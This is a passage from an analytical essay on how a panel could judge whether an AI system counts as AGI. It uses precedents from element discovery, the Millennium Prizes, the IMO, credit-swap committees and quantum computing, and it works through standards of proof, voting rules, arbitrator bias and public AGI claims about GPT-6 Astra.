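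The ruling also did not settle what to call the elements. Different countries were still using rival names when Greenwood wrote, and IUPAC settled the names only later in 1997. Similarly, a developer could keep using the term "AGI" in its advertising after an AGI panel ruled against it.

### The false and the true element 118

In 1999 a Berkeley team announced that it had made three atoms of element 118 by firing krypton at lead. One member, Victor Ninov, had processed all the raw data, according to the American Physical Society. Laboratories in Germany and Japan could not reproduce the result, and neither could Berkeley. The team then went back to its original files. *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei*, a retraction of a few sentences by Gregorich, Loveland and colleagues, reported that the decays they had described were not in those files. Physics World's *Element 118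 disappears two years after it was discovered* (2001) notes that the formal retraction in 2002 followed an investigation into alleged misconduct by Ninov.

The unions' judges never had to rule on the false claim, because other physicists had already exposed it. But they did have to review a claim from another laboratory, in Darmstadt, which had reported four decay chains as evidence for element 110 and later could not reconstruct one of them from its original data. Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2003) upheld the discovery in *On the claims for discovery of elements* because the other three chains were still persuasive. An AGI panel should ask for a developer's raw outputs as well as its scores, and should hesitate to approve a claim that would fail if one result turned out to be wrong.

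A collaboration between Dubna and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California reported the real element 118 in 2006. It had seen three similar chains of decays, in which the new nucleus gave off one alpha particle after another. Each alpha particle carries away two protons, so the chain should run from 118 to 116 to 114 and sometimes 112. If physicists have already identified any of these product nuclei, they can count back to the original element. None had been identified at the time, so the judges refused to recognize the discovery, although they found the data consistent.

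Other experiments then filled the gap. Calcium has 20 protons and plutonium has 94, so they make element 114 when they fuse. In 2009 and 2010, teams at Berkeley made element 114 this way and saw decays that matched those in the chains from element 118. The Dubna collaboration also saw a fourth chain in 2012. *Discovery of the element with atomic number Z = 118* (Karol, Barber and colleagues, 2016) accepted the 2006 claim more than nine years after the collaboration published it.

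The 1991 working group preferred confirmation by a different method because a second team that follows the same procedure with the same material may repeat the same unnoticed error. For an AGI panel, rerunning a developer's benchmark would be weaker confirmation than having a second team write its own tasks and use its own harness. The group also allowed judges to waive confirmation if the data left no reasonable doubt and a repeat would be unreasonably burdensome. AI developers could rarely qualify for that waiver, since running a model again costs far less than months of particle accelerator time.

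### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and decides who wins the prizes. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions. The solution must have appeared in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, and at least two years must have passed since publication. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must answer the question in the problem's official description. If the institute then thinks a solution merits detailed examination, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it.

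The institute thus leaves most of the checking to others. It can judge whether mathematicians accept a proof by looking at the papers, conferences and awards devoted to that proof. It takes no submissions, because it expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable". It has awarded one prize, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman, who began posting his proof online in 2002, declined the prize (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

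The institute does not have to explain its decisions, and it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its boards agree to release them. Its decisions cannot be appealed, though it may reconsider a refusal two years after new information comes to light. Mathematicians can accept this because they can read the proof themselves, and whether it is correct does not depend on the institute awarding the money. People without access to an internal AI model would have to rely entirely on the panel's word.

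Two AI proofs tested these rules in 2026. The mathematician Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and requires a proof of any one. In A and B, the fluid always flows smoothly and no outside force acts on it. In C and D, the flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI reports that its proof establishes C and D. It therefore meets the written criterion but leaves open whether the flow can break down without an outside force.

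Many experts had pictured the problem without the force. Scientific American reported that some might regard the solution as a loophole, which would put the institute in a difficult position. OpenAI has the better case on the wording, since the institute's rules refer to the official description and not to what experts had in mind. For some of the other problems, the rules provide a smaller award for a counterexample that removes only a special case. They don't provide one for Navier–Stokes, so the institute would have to create a smaller award or choose between the full prize and nothing.

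A definition of AGI could fail in the same way. If a contract required a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, a developer might satisfy it with a system that does thousands of routine jobs very well but cannot learn a new one. The other party would object that nobody had meant this, but a judge who followed the text would have to rule for the developer.

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he posted it on his own website in a formal language that computers can check, not as a conventional paper. The two-year period has not started unless the institute accepts that as publication.

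On December 4, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the formally verified proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Its rules, last revised in 2018, require general acceptance and do not mention understanding. The institute explained that acceptance flows from understanding. This hardly needed saying when mathematicians could accept a proof only by following it or by trusting colleagues who had. Now that a computer can establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it, mathematicians could accept a proof without understanding it, and the institute has chosen the stricter reading, which requires both. It is entitled to do so because it alone interprets its rules. If a panel did this in a commercial dispute, it would seem to the losing side to be adding a condition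 after the fact.

Credit is also unsettled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges work by both mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. The rules allow the institute's award to include people who did crucial earlier work. They also refer to winners as persons and provide for their heirs, which suggests that whoever wrote them did not have a company or an AI in mind.

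The two-year wait suits mathematics because a theorem doesn't change while people examine it. A panel that took two years to rule on GPT-6 Astra would answer in September 2028, when the model would probably be of mainly historical interest. That delay might be acceptable for an honor, but a company whose license depended on the ruling would need an answer much sooner.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

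In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Both systems got full marks on the first five of six seven-point problems and nothing on the sixth, so each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

DeepMind and OpenAI used different judges. DeepMind had arranged for the Olympiad's official coordinators to mark its answers by the standards they used for students. OpenAI recruited three former medalists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. OpenAI announced its result on July 19 and got the first headlines. DeepMind announced its result on July 21, and its leaders said they had waited for official confirmation at the organizers' request.

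Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's effort, objected that OpenAI could not claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which outsiders did not have. His objection had some merit, because losing a single point would have meant silver. If each of OpenAI's five solutions had a 5 percent chance of losing a point under those guidelines (an invented figure), OpenAI would have had a 23 percent chance of getting silver.

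The difference in judges mattered little because OpenAI published its proofs. Any mathematician could look for a gap, and nobody is known to have found a serious one. OpenAI had picked the medalists, but their verdict was believable mainly because others could check it. If OpenAI had kept the proofs secret, the official coordinators' verdict would have been much more credible than the medalists'.

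The Olympiad's official coordinators could establish that DeepMind's proofs were correct, but not that an AI had written them alone within the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organizers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. A claim of AGI would depend far more on those conditions than on the answers. Even an official AGI panel would therefore need to check how the work was produced, which is harder than marking it.

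### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults or has another "credit event" defined in the contract. Traders need to know within days whether a credit event has occurred. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees, made up of firms that have money at stake, have decided this for the whole market. They follow rules from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body.

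A full committee has 15 voting members: ten banks that deal in swaps and five investment firms. Deciding that a credit event has occurred takes an 80 percent supermajority, or 12 of 15 votes. If neither "yes" nor "no" gets that many, the question goes to three outside reviewers, usually experienced lawyers, who read written arguments and hear the case. The committees publish how each firm voted. They rely mostly on public evidence, such as a missed payment or the terms of a bond exchange.

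Their best-known dispute was over Greece in 2012, when the government was asking private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth far less. On March 1, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred. Under the contract, a restructuring had to bind all holders, and investors could still refuse the exchange. Critics asked what the insurance was for if it did not cover losses of more than half the bonds' face value. On March 9, Greece used a new law to force the exchange on holders who had refused, and the same committee ruled unanimously that this was a credit event. Sellers of swaps paid about $2.5 billion.

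Both rulings were probably right, and the committee deserves credit for giving an unpopular answer on March 1. But many members both bought and sold protection across thousands of contracts, and expected to trade under the same rules for years. They had reason to want predictable interpretations, even when a ruling lost them money. OpenAI and Microsoft lacked that reason because they had one contract and would probably have needed only one ruling. A committee of AI companies with a stake in the outcome would therefore be a poor copy of ISDA's.

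Traders have also exploited the criterion. In 2018 the investment firm GSO offered the American homebuilder Hovnanian cheap financing on the condition that it skip an interest payment it could easily afford, which would trigger a payout on swaps GSO had bought. The parties settled before the scheme was complete, and in 2019 ISDA changed its standard terms so that a missed payment would generally count only if it was linked to a decline in the borrower's ability to pay. Drafters of an AGI contract should expect similar attempts to exploit it, such as an AI developer training a model on the tasks the contract lists.

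Reform of the committees themselves has been slower. In 2024 ISDA published a review it had commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. The review recommended adding independent members and publishing fuller reasons for decisions, among other changes. An AGI panel would need both from the start because it would have no earlier rulings to guide it.

### Quantum computing

No arbiter ruled on Google's claim of "quantum supremacy". In October 2019 the company reported in *Nature* that its Sycamore processor had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the most powerful conventional supercomputer about 10,000 years. The calculation, sampling from the output of random quantum circuits, had no immediate practical use. Google chose it because it is easy for a quantum computer and hard for a conventional one.

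A draft of the paper had leaked, so IBM was able to reply two days before it was published. Its researchers estimated that the same supercomputer could do the job in two and a half days if it also used its disk storage. They added that Google had not met the standard, because John Preskill, the physicist who coined the term, meant it for tasks that conventional computers cannot do.

This dispute was partly about a fact and partly about the word "supremacy." IBM never ran its simulation, but by 2022 Chinese researchers had found a way to do the calculation in hours on ordinary graphics chips, which showed that Google's estimate had been far too high. Even at the two and a half days IBM estimated, the supercomputer would have been about 1,000 times slower than Sycamore, and whether that amounts to "supremacy" depends on the definition. Nobody had the authority to choose one, so both companies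 kept to their own accounts.

In 2024 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to determine whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA counts a machine as useful if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. In the first stage, which lasts about six months, a company describes its design. In the second, which lasts a year, government experts examine the company's confidential development plan and look for reasons it might fail. In the third, they test the hardware. About a dozen companies had reached the second stage by the end of 2025.

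Companies agree to this scrutiny because DARPA pays them, keeps their secrets and does not rank them against one another. Outsiders learn little more than who has advanced, which is a real weakness because a company can advertise its promotion to the next stage and they cannot judge how narrowly it passed. But DARPA avoids the worst problem of 2019 by stating what it wants as a customer before anyone has built it, and by leaving the question of supremacy to others. A government could similarly ask whether an AI system can do a particular department's work for less than the department now spends, and have its own staff test the system under confidentiality. It would get a useful answer without having to decide whether the system is AGI.

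### Finding a fact or choosing a definition

In some of these disputes, judges had to decide whether the facts met a definition the parties already shared, while in others someone had to choose the definition. For example, astronomers agreed on Pluto's size and orbit in 2006, but they reclassified it as a dwarf planet by voting for a definition of "planet" that required a body to have cleared its orbital neighborhood. Most of the other cases involved both tasks.

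| Case | Fact to find | Choice to make |
|---|---|---|
| New elements | Whether a nucleus with a new atomic number had existed | How to credit a laboratory that saw an element before anyone could prove it |
| Millennium Prizes | Whether the proof is correct | Whether acceptance requires human understanding |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Whether each proof earned full marks | Whether an AI must work under students' conditions to deserve a medal |
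| Credit default swaps | Whether an event met the contract's terms | Whether the terms should cover engineered defaults |
| Quantum supremacy | How long a conventional computer would take | How large an advantage counts as supremacy |
| Pluto | None in dispute | What counts as a planet |

Judging AGI would arguably be mostly a matter of finding facts. A panel appointed under a contract would have to apply the wording the parties had agreed on. Vague wording need not prevent a factual ruling, since the judges of claims to have discovered new chemical elements managed with "reasonable doubt". The choice of definition would also stop mattering once a system met all of them, just as astronomers can disagree about what counts as a planet without doubting that Jupiter is one.

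The case against comparing AGI to the discovery of a new element is stronger for now. A nucleus has a whole number of protons, so the judges of new elements had a sharp boundary and only had to decide whether the evidence showed that somebody had crossed it. AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, so people have to choose where AGI begins. Researchers at Berkeley and Dubna disagreed about what their experiments had detected. Two judges of GPT-6 Astra could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it is AGI because only one of them counts physical work, and more evidence would not resolve that disagreement.

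Deciding whether a system is AGI therefore resembles deciding whether Pluto is a planet more than it resembles confirming the discovery of element 118, at least until the parties to a dispute agree on the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the pass mark. A panel would then have a question much like the chemists' and could use their methods. The astronomers could choose a definition by vote partly because no company stood to gain billions of dollars from the result. An AGI panel that had to choose its definition after seeing the system would know which company each option favored.

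When new methods made the criteria for discovering an element out of date, the international chemistry and physics unions set up a group to revise them before anyone made new claims, according to IUPAC's *On the discovery of new elements*. The group first met in 2017 and reported a year later. Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* noted that the group suggested how much weight to give different techniques, but again declined to write a checklist that would decide a discovery by the number of items met. AI developers release new models every few months, so anyone who wants to revise a definition of AGI between claims has much less time.

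## How sure a panel must be and how it should vote

Even if two companies have agreed on a definition of AGI, the people judging a claim will rarely be certain that a system meets it. How much doubt they should accept depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The standard of proof

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system meets the criterion. Let C_f be the cost of a false declaration (the panel approves a system that falls short) and C_m the cost of a missed one (it rejects a system that qualifies). Approving the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_m. Approval is therefore the cheaper choice when

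p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a false declaration is four times as bad as a missed one, a panel should be more than 4/5, or 80 percent, sure before it makes a declaration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to courts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if it is more than 90 percent sure of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50 percent.

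In a dispute over payments, how sure a panel must be depends on how much money each mistake would misdirect, since a dollar that Microsoft wrongly loses matters as much as a dollar that OpenAI wrongly pays. If the amounts are equal, the panel should approve when it is more than 50 percent sure, but one mistake may last longer than the other. Suppose, to use invented terms, that approval permanently ends payments of $10 billion a year that had four years left to run, while a rejected developer can apply again after a year. A false declaration would then misdirect $40 billion and a missed one $10 billion, so the threshold would be 80 percent. If the developer could reapply after a month, a missed declaration would misdirect only about $0.8 billion, and the threshold would be 98 percent.

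A safety rule for the same system needs a much lower bar, as in the precautionary decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made about their own models. If omitting needed safeguards is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the bar is 10 percent. A 30 percent chance that the system qualifies is then enough to require the safeguards but not to end the payments. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes proposals to set the bar for preventive criminal sanctions with the same kind of calculation.

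Scientists on a panel might prefer the convention their journals use, which is to accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, consider it ill-suited to policy because the threshold stays the same however serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

A panel that approves claims only when it is at least 80 percent sure should expect at most one approval in five to be wrong, provided its probabilities are accurate. But if it is usually 97 percent sure when it approves a claim, about 3 percent of its approvals will be wrong.

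Even a high probability may not be enough to justify approval. In a puzzle discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an unidentified bus injures a woman in a town where one company owns 80 percent of the buses. Few people would hold the company liable on that figure alone. One response, from the legal scholar Dale Nance, is that a court should also expect reasonably complete evidence. Likewise, if an AGI panel can test a system, it should not approve it just because forecasters give it an 85 percent chance of qualifying. If a developer withholds records that a careful judge would want, the panel should lower p, its estimate of the probability that the system qualifies.

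### How much a test result proves

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system is AGI, and it uses a test that 95 percent of AGI systems and 40 percent of other systems would pass (all invented figures). Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are AGI and 285 of those pass. Of the 700 that are not AGI, 280 also pass. About half of the systems that pass are AGI, so a pass raises the panel's probability from 30 to about 50 percent.

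If the tests are independent, each further pass multiplies the odds by 95/40, or about 2.4. A second pass raises the probability to 71 percent and a third to 85 percent, which is above a bar of 80 percent.

The panel would learn more from a failure than from a pass. Only 15 of the 300 qualifying systems would fail the first test, compared with 420 of the 700 others, so a failure would cut the probability that a system qualifies from 30 to about 3 percent. These figures assume that the test is sound. If a bad harness made 30 percent of qualifying systems fail, the probability would fall only to 18 percent.

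The panel could estimate the 40 percent by running the test on models that everyone agrees are not AGI. The 95 percent is harder because there is no agreed set of AGI systems to test. The panel could test capable people instead, though a test that suits people may not suit a machine.

Members may also disagree about the starting probability. For forensic evidence, the statisticians Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps recommend showing how the result depends on it, and a panel could do the same.

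| Starting probability | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 39% | 60% |
| 30% | 50% | 71% | 85% |
| 60% | 78% | 89% | 95% |

If a yes vote requires 80 percent confidence, a member who started at 60 percent would vote yes after two passed tests, while one who started at 10 percent would need five. If members publish their starting estimates, readers can tell whether they disagreed about the tests or already disagreed before seeing any.

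### Tests that share a flaw

If two security cameras point at the same spot and one films a man who merely looks like the defendant, the other will probably film him too, so treating the second recording as separate evidence overstates the case against the defendant. AI tests can share errors in the same way. Suppose that 90 percent of the systems that fall short but pass the first test also pass the second, and that 90 percent of those pass the third. Three passes then raise the panel's probability that a system has reached the capability level from 30 percent to only 53 percent, compared with 85 percent if the tests were independent.

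Leaked questions can cause this. In an experiment described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (language models before their later training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test with their official answers, and once it copied a typo from the original. It reproduced 96 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80 percent of the math problems in GSM8K. A panel that counted these three tests as separate passes would mostly have been measuring the model's memory.

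ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, 85.2. When the researchers counted its answer to every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. That correction is too harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination mostly raised their scores without changing their order. This should reassure a customer who wants the better of two models, but a panel with a fixed pass mark could still pass a system that falls short if contamination has raised its score above the mark.

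A shared harness can also move several scores in the same direction. A model may fail three long tasks because the harness discards its reasoning between steps, or pass all three because the developer tuned the harness for such tasks.

Even without leaks, different benchmarks overlap heavily. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis had run with a single harness. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and one underlying dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

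Good tests of general ability ought to agree, so these correlations don't prove that the tests share a flaw. The panel only needs to know whether a system that falls short but passes one test is more likely to pass the next, and with correlations this high, it probably is.

Besides bringing in a second team with its own tasks and harness, the panel can alter familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 84 percent of attempts on 89 coding tasks, but in 68 percent of attempts on versions with changed requirements or starting code.

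### Counting the votes

The next table assumes that each neutral member is right 80 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A partisan always votes for the party that appointed them.

| Panel | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One neutral member | 80% |
| Three neutral members | 90% |
| A neutral chair and one partisan from each side | 80% |
| Three neutral members and one partisan from each side | 90% |
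| Five neutral members | 94% |

On the three-member panel with two partisans, the partisans' votes cancel out and the chair decides alone. Adding two neutral members makes the panel as accurate as three neutral judges.

Larger panels help less if the members can all make the same mistake. If leaked test questions mislead every member in one case out of ten, even a panel of a hundred can't be right more than 90 percent of the time.

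A supermajority, such as the 80 percent that ISDA's committees require, makes approval harder still. On a five-member panel with two opposing partisans, the four votes needed for approval would have to include all three neutral members. The panel would approve fewer than 1 percent of systems that fall short, but would reject almost half of those that qualify. On a three-member panel with two opposing partisans, requiring unanimity would block every disputed claim. It is better to set a high standard of proof and let a simple majority decide whether the evidence meets it.

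Members could also state their probabilities, with the panel comparing the middle one to a set threshold. If five members give 99, 85, 75, 70 and 5 percent, the middle figure is 75, which falls short of a threshold of 80. A partisan who says 5 instead of 50 to lower the result would change the average but not the middle figure. Readers would also learn how close the decision was.

The panel's rules should also specify whether members vote on the whole claim or on its parts, because the two methods can give opposite results. For example, three members might agree that AGI must be autonomous enough, good enough and broad enough, but each might think the system fails a different one of these requirements. Each requirement would then pass by two votes to one, so a vote on the parts would approve the claim even though all three members would reject it in a vote on the whole.

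### How partisan appointees are

The best evidence on appointees comes from arbitration, where the parties to a dispute pay private judges to settle it. When a foreign investor brings a claim against a government, each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides.

Dissents suggest that many appointees favor their own side. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, van den Berg (2015) reports that he surveyed about 150 investment rulings and found separate opinions by party appointees in 34 of them (22 percent), all written by the losing side's appointee. His count includes very minor disagreements, such as whether interest should compound quarterly. *A question of impartiality*, by Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, found a less extreme pattern in 117 dissents. The losing side's appointees dissented about three times as often as other arbitrators.

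Such records can't show why appointees dissent. A party may have chosen someone who already shared its view of the law and would have voted the same way whoever made the appointment.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, therefore ran an experiment. They gave professional arbitrators a short imaginary case and asked how the parties should split the costs. They randomly told some participants that one of the parties had appointed them and told others that they didn't know who had. Among 266 participants, those told that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*. Because the researchers assigned the appointments at random, the parties' choice of like-minded arbitrators can't explain the difference. But arbitrators have a lot of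 discretion in dividing costs, and answering a survey alone is unlike deliberating with two colleagues over a long case.

A bias of that size doesn't necessarily make a panel less accurate if each side's appointee is equally biased toward that side. For example, each appointee might always be right when their own side deserves to win, and right 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. With a neutral chair, the majority would then be right 92 percent of the time, slightly more often than with three neutral members.

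However, each party could gain by choosing somebody more partisan. If OpenAI's appointee always voted for OpenAI and Microsoft's had only the milder bias, the panel would approve 20 percent of OpenAI's bad claims, up from 8 percent, without rejecting more of its good ones. Microsoft would then have reason to appoint a partisan too, which would leave the decision to the chair.

Arbitrators have career reasons both to show some partisanship and to limit it. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) followed 472 arbitrators in cases completed by 2022 and found that after a first dissent, they were more likely to serve as a party's appointee and less likely to preside. This correlation doesn't establish that dissenting caused the change. An AGI panel might sit only once, so its members would have little reason to protect their chances of presiding later, but they might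 well want a job at an AI company.

### The case for letting parties appoint

In Peinhardt and Miller's data, 86 percent of cases ended without a dissent, so the losing side's appointee usually accepted the ruling, at least in public. A panel whose appointees always vote for the side that appointed them is therefore a worst case.

Charles Brower, an arbitrator who has often dissented, argues that a losing party is less likely to challenge a tribunal that it helped to form (*The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*). The dispute over new chemical elements gives his argument some support, since Berkeley had no scientist on the working group and rejected its ruling. An appointee who knows how a developer tests its models can also stop the other panel members from misreading the evidence.

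Van den Berg thinks a list procedure, in which a neutral body typically proposes names and each side strikes out those it objects to, might be a better way to choose arbitrators. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* explores another proposal, which is to hide from arbitrators who appointed them. A reader of the Wolters Kluwer article doubted that this would work for long, because arbitrators could guess who had appointed them once they heard the arguments.

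A five-member panel could combine the two approaches, with one member appointed by each side and three chosen from a list. Each company would have someone it trusted on the panel, and even if those two always voted for their own side, the majority decision would be as reliable as that of three neutral judges.

### What to settle before the first claim

Once a developer has made a claim, both sides can see which rules would help them. If the evidence pointed to a probability of about 70 percent, the developer would argue for a bar of 50 and its opponent for 80. Microsoft and OpenAI published no such rules for their 2025 panel. A panel's founding document should fix:

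- the criterion, including the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the pass mark;
- the system judged, identified by version, harness, number of agents and permitted human help;
- the access members get to internal models, raw outputs, training records and staff;
- the standard of proof, with the costs that justify it;
- the vote, including the majority required and whether members vote on the whole claim or its parts;
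- conflicts of interest, including who appoints and pays members and which jobs they may not take afterward;
- published reasons, with each member's probability and a note of anything redacted;
- the appeal, including who hears it, on what grounds, and how soon a rejected developer may apply again;
- a review date, after which changes to the rules apply only to new claims.

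## Judging the claims that AGI has already arrived

No one has announced the arrival of AGI under rules like these. The announcements came in essays, interviews, a press briefing and a social media post, and other people then judged them by their own standards.

### Claims before September 2026

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay arguing that AGI was already here. Musser explains that they relied on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. He thinks language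 and reasoning are not as cleanly separated in language models as they are in people, some of whom can still do math or play chess after losing their language to brain damage.

His usage is close to what the term first meant. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" around 2001 to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. In that original sense, the 2023 claim was reasonable. The systems it described would not have satisfied OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which required a system that outperformed people. Agüera y Arcas had a stake in the claim because his employer sells AI, though the essay credited competitors' models too.

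In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. They said general intelligence requires a wide range of abilities and enough depth in each, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also argued that people judge one another's intelligence from what others say and do, so demanding a different kind of proof from a machine would be inconsistent.

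The philosopher Edward Feser replied that AI does not have human-level intelligence and that the four academics had defined intelligence inadequately. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a blog post that endorses his reply, calls their definition "loose" and "hazy". It also disputes an investment firm's claim of AGI from around the same time. The academics had less to gain than the firm, and they at least stated a criterion. But they did not quantify "enough" depth, so a reader who requires slightly more of it can accept all their evidence and still reject their conclusion.

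### Altman, Brockman and Huang

In the days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But in July, according to Gizmodo, he had said "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means a later stage than AGI, when AI improves too fast for people to keep up, and the term is no better defined than AGI.

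Greg Brockman discussed the term at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its release. Brockman thought how a model stores its memories was a detail, and cared more about whether the system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. This was the closest he came to a criterion, and he didn't specify how well a system would have to meet it.

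In the same interview he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

At the press briefing on September 3, Brockman said that people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked about a formal declaration, he didn't make one and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, but that Brockman, its president, personally was.

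Even his exact words are hard to establish. Constantin, citing the Washington Post, reports that he first left readers to decide for themselves, then told reporters "I think we're there." The AGI Society attributes a nearly identical sentence to the Stratechery interview, but the published transcript doesn't contain it, so it probably comes from the briefing. An adjudicator would want a signed statement from the company, because the same words can express a personal opinion or a corporate declaration.

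On September 6, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." He was reacting to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of his company's chips. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026) reported that 400,000 more were on the way. The number of chips indicates how much OpenAI put into training, not what the model can do. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) noted that Huang posted the claim on the social network X rather than making it on an earnings call, where analysts could have asked him what he meant.

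This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. AGI could not have arrived by March and again in September unless he had changed his definition.

Investors largely ignored him. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow and invest. In a simple textbook model, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to the real rate. If investors had begun to expect annual growth of 10 percent instead of 2, rates would have risen by about eight points, and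 nothing like that happened. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence about AGI, because someone could believe that Astra is as capable as a person and still expect companies to take decades to reorganize around it.

### The people who acted as judges

The AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with previously proposed tests of general intelligence a week after the launch. Some of these tests are old and informal. The coffee test, for example, requires a robot to enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. For the Turing test, and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, the society's table relies on "prior GPT evidence". This is a reasonable inference, since a newer model can usually do what an older one could, but a panel ruling on one identified system could not accept it. The society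 also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

It is hard to judge whether Astra is AGI from the tests OpenAI did run. The society lists scores of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Unless people have done the same tasks, a judge can't tell whether 41.4 percent is better or worse than a typical office worker would score. The society has no known financial stake in the answer, but it runs a conference and a journal on AGI, so it has reason to want the term to keep a scientific meaning.

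Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, gave the clearest yes. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It had also described four stages, of which the first was "competent" AGI. In September 2026 it scored Astra on each ability:

- Tool-building: present, because Astra wrote its own program libraries while playing unfamiliar games.
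- Self-learning: barely present, because Astra learned during a session but kept nothing afterward.
- Collaboration: the weakest of the three, though current models can already clarify a goal through conversation, "if unreliably".

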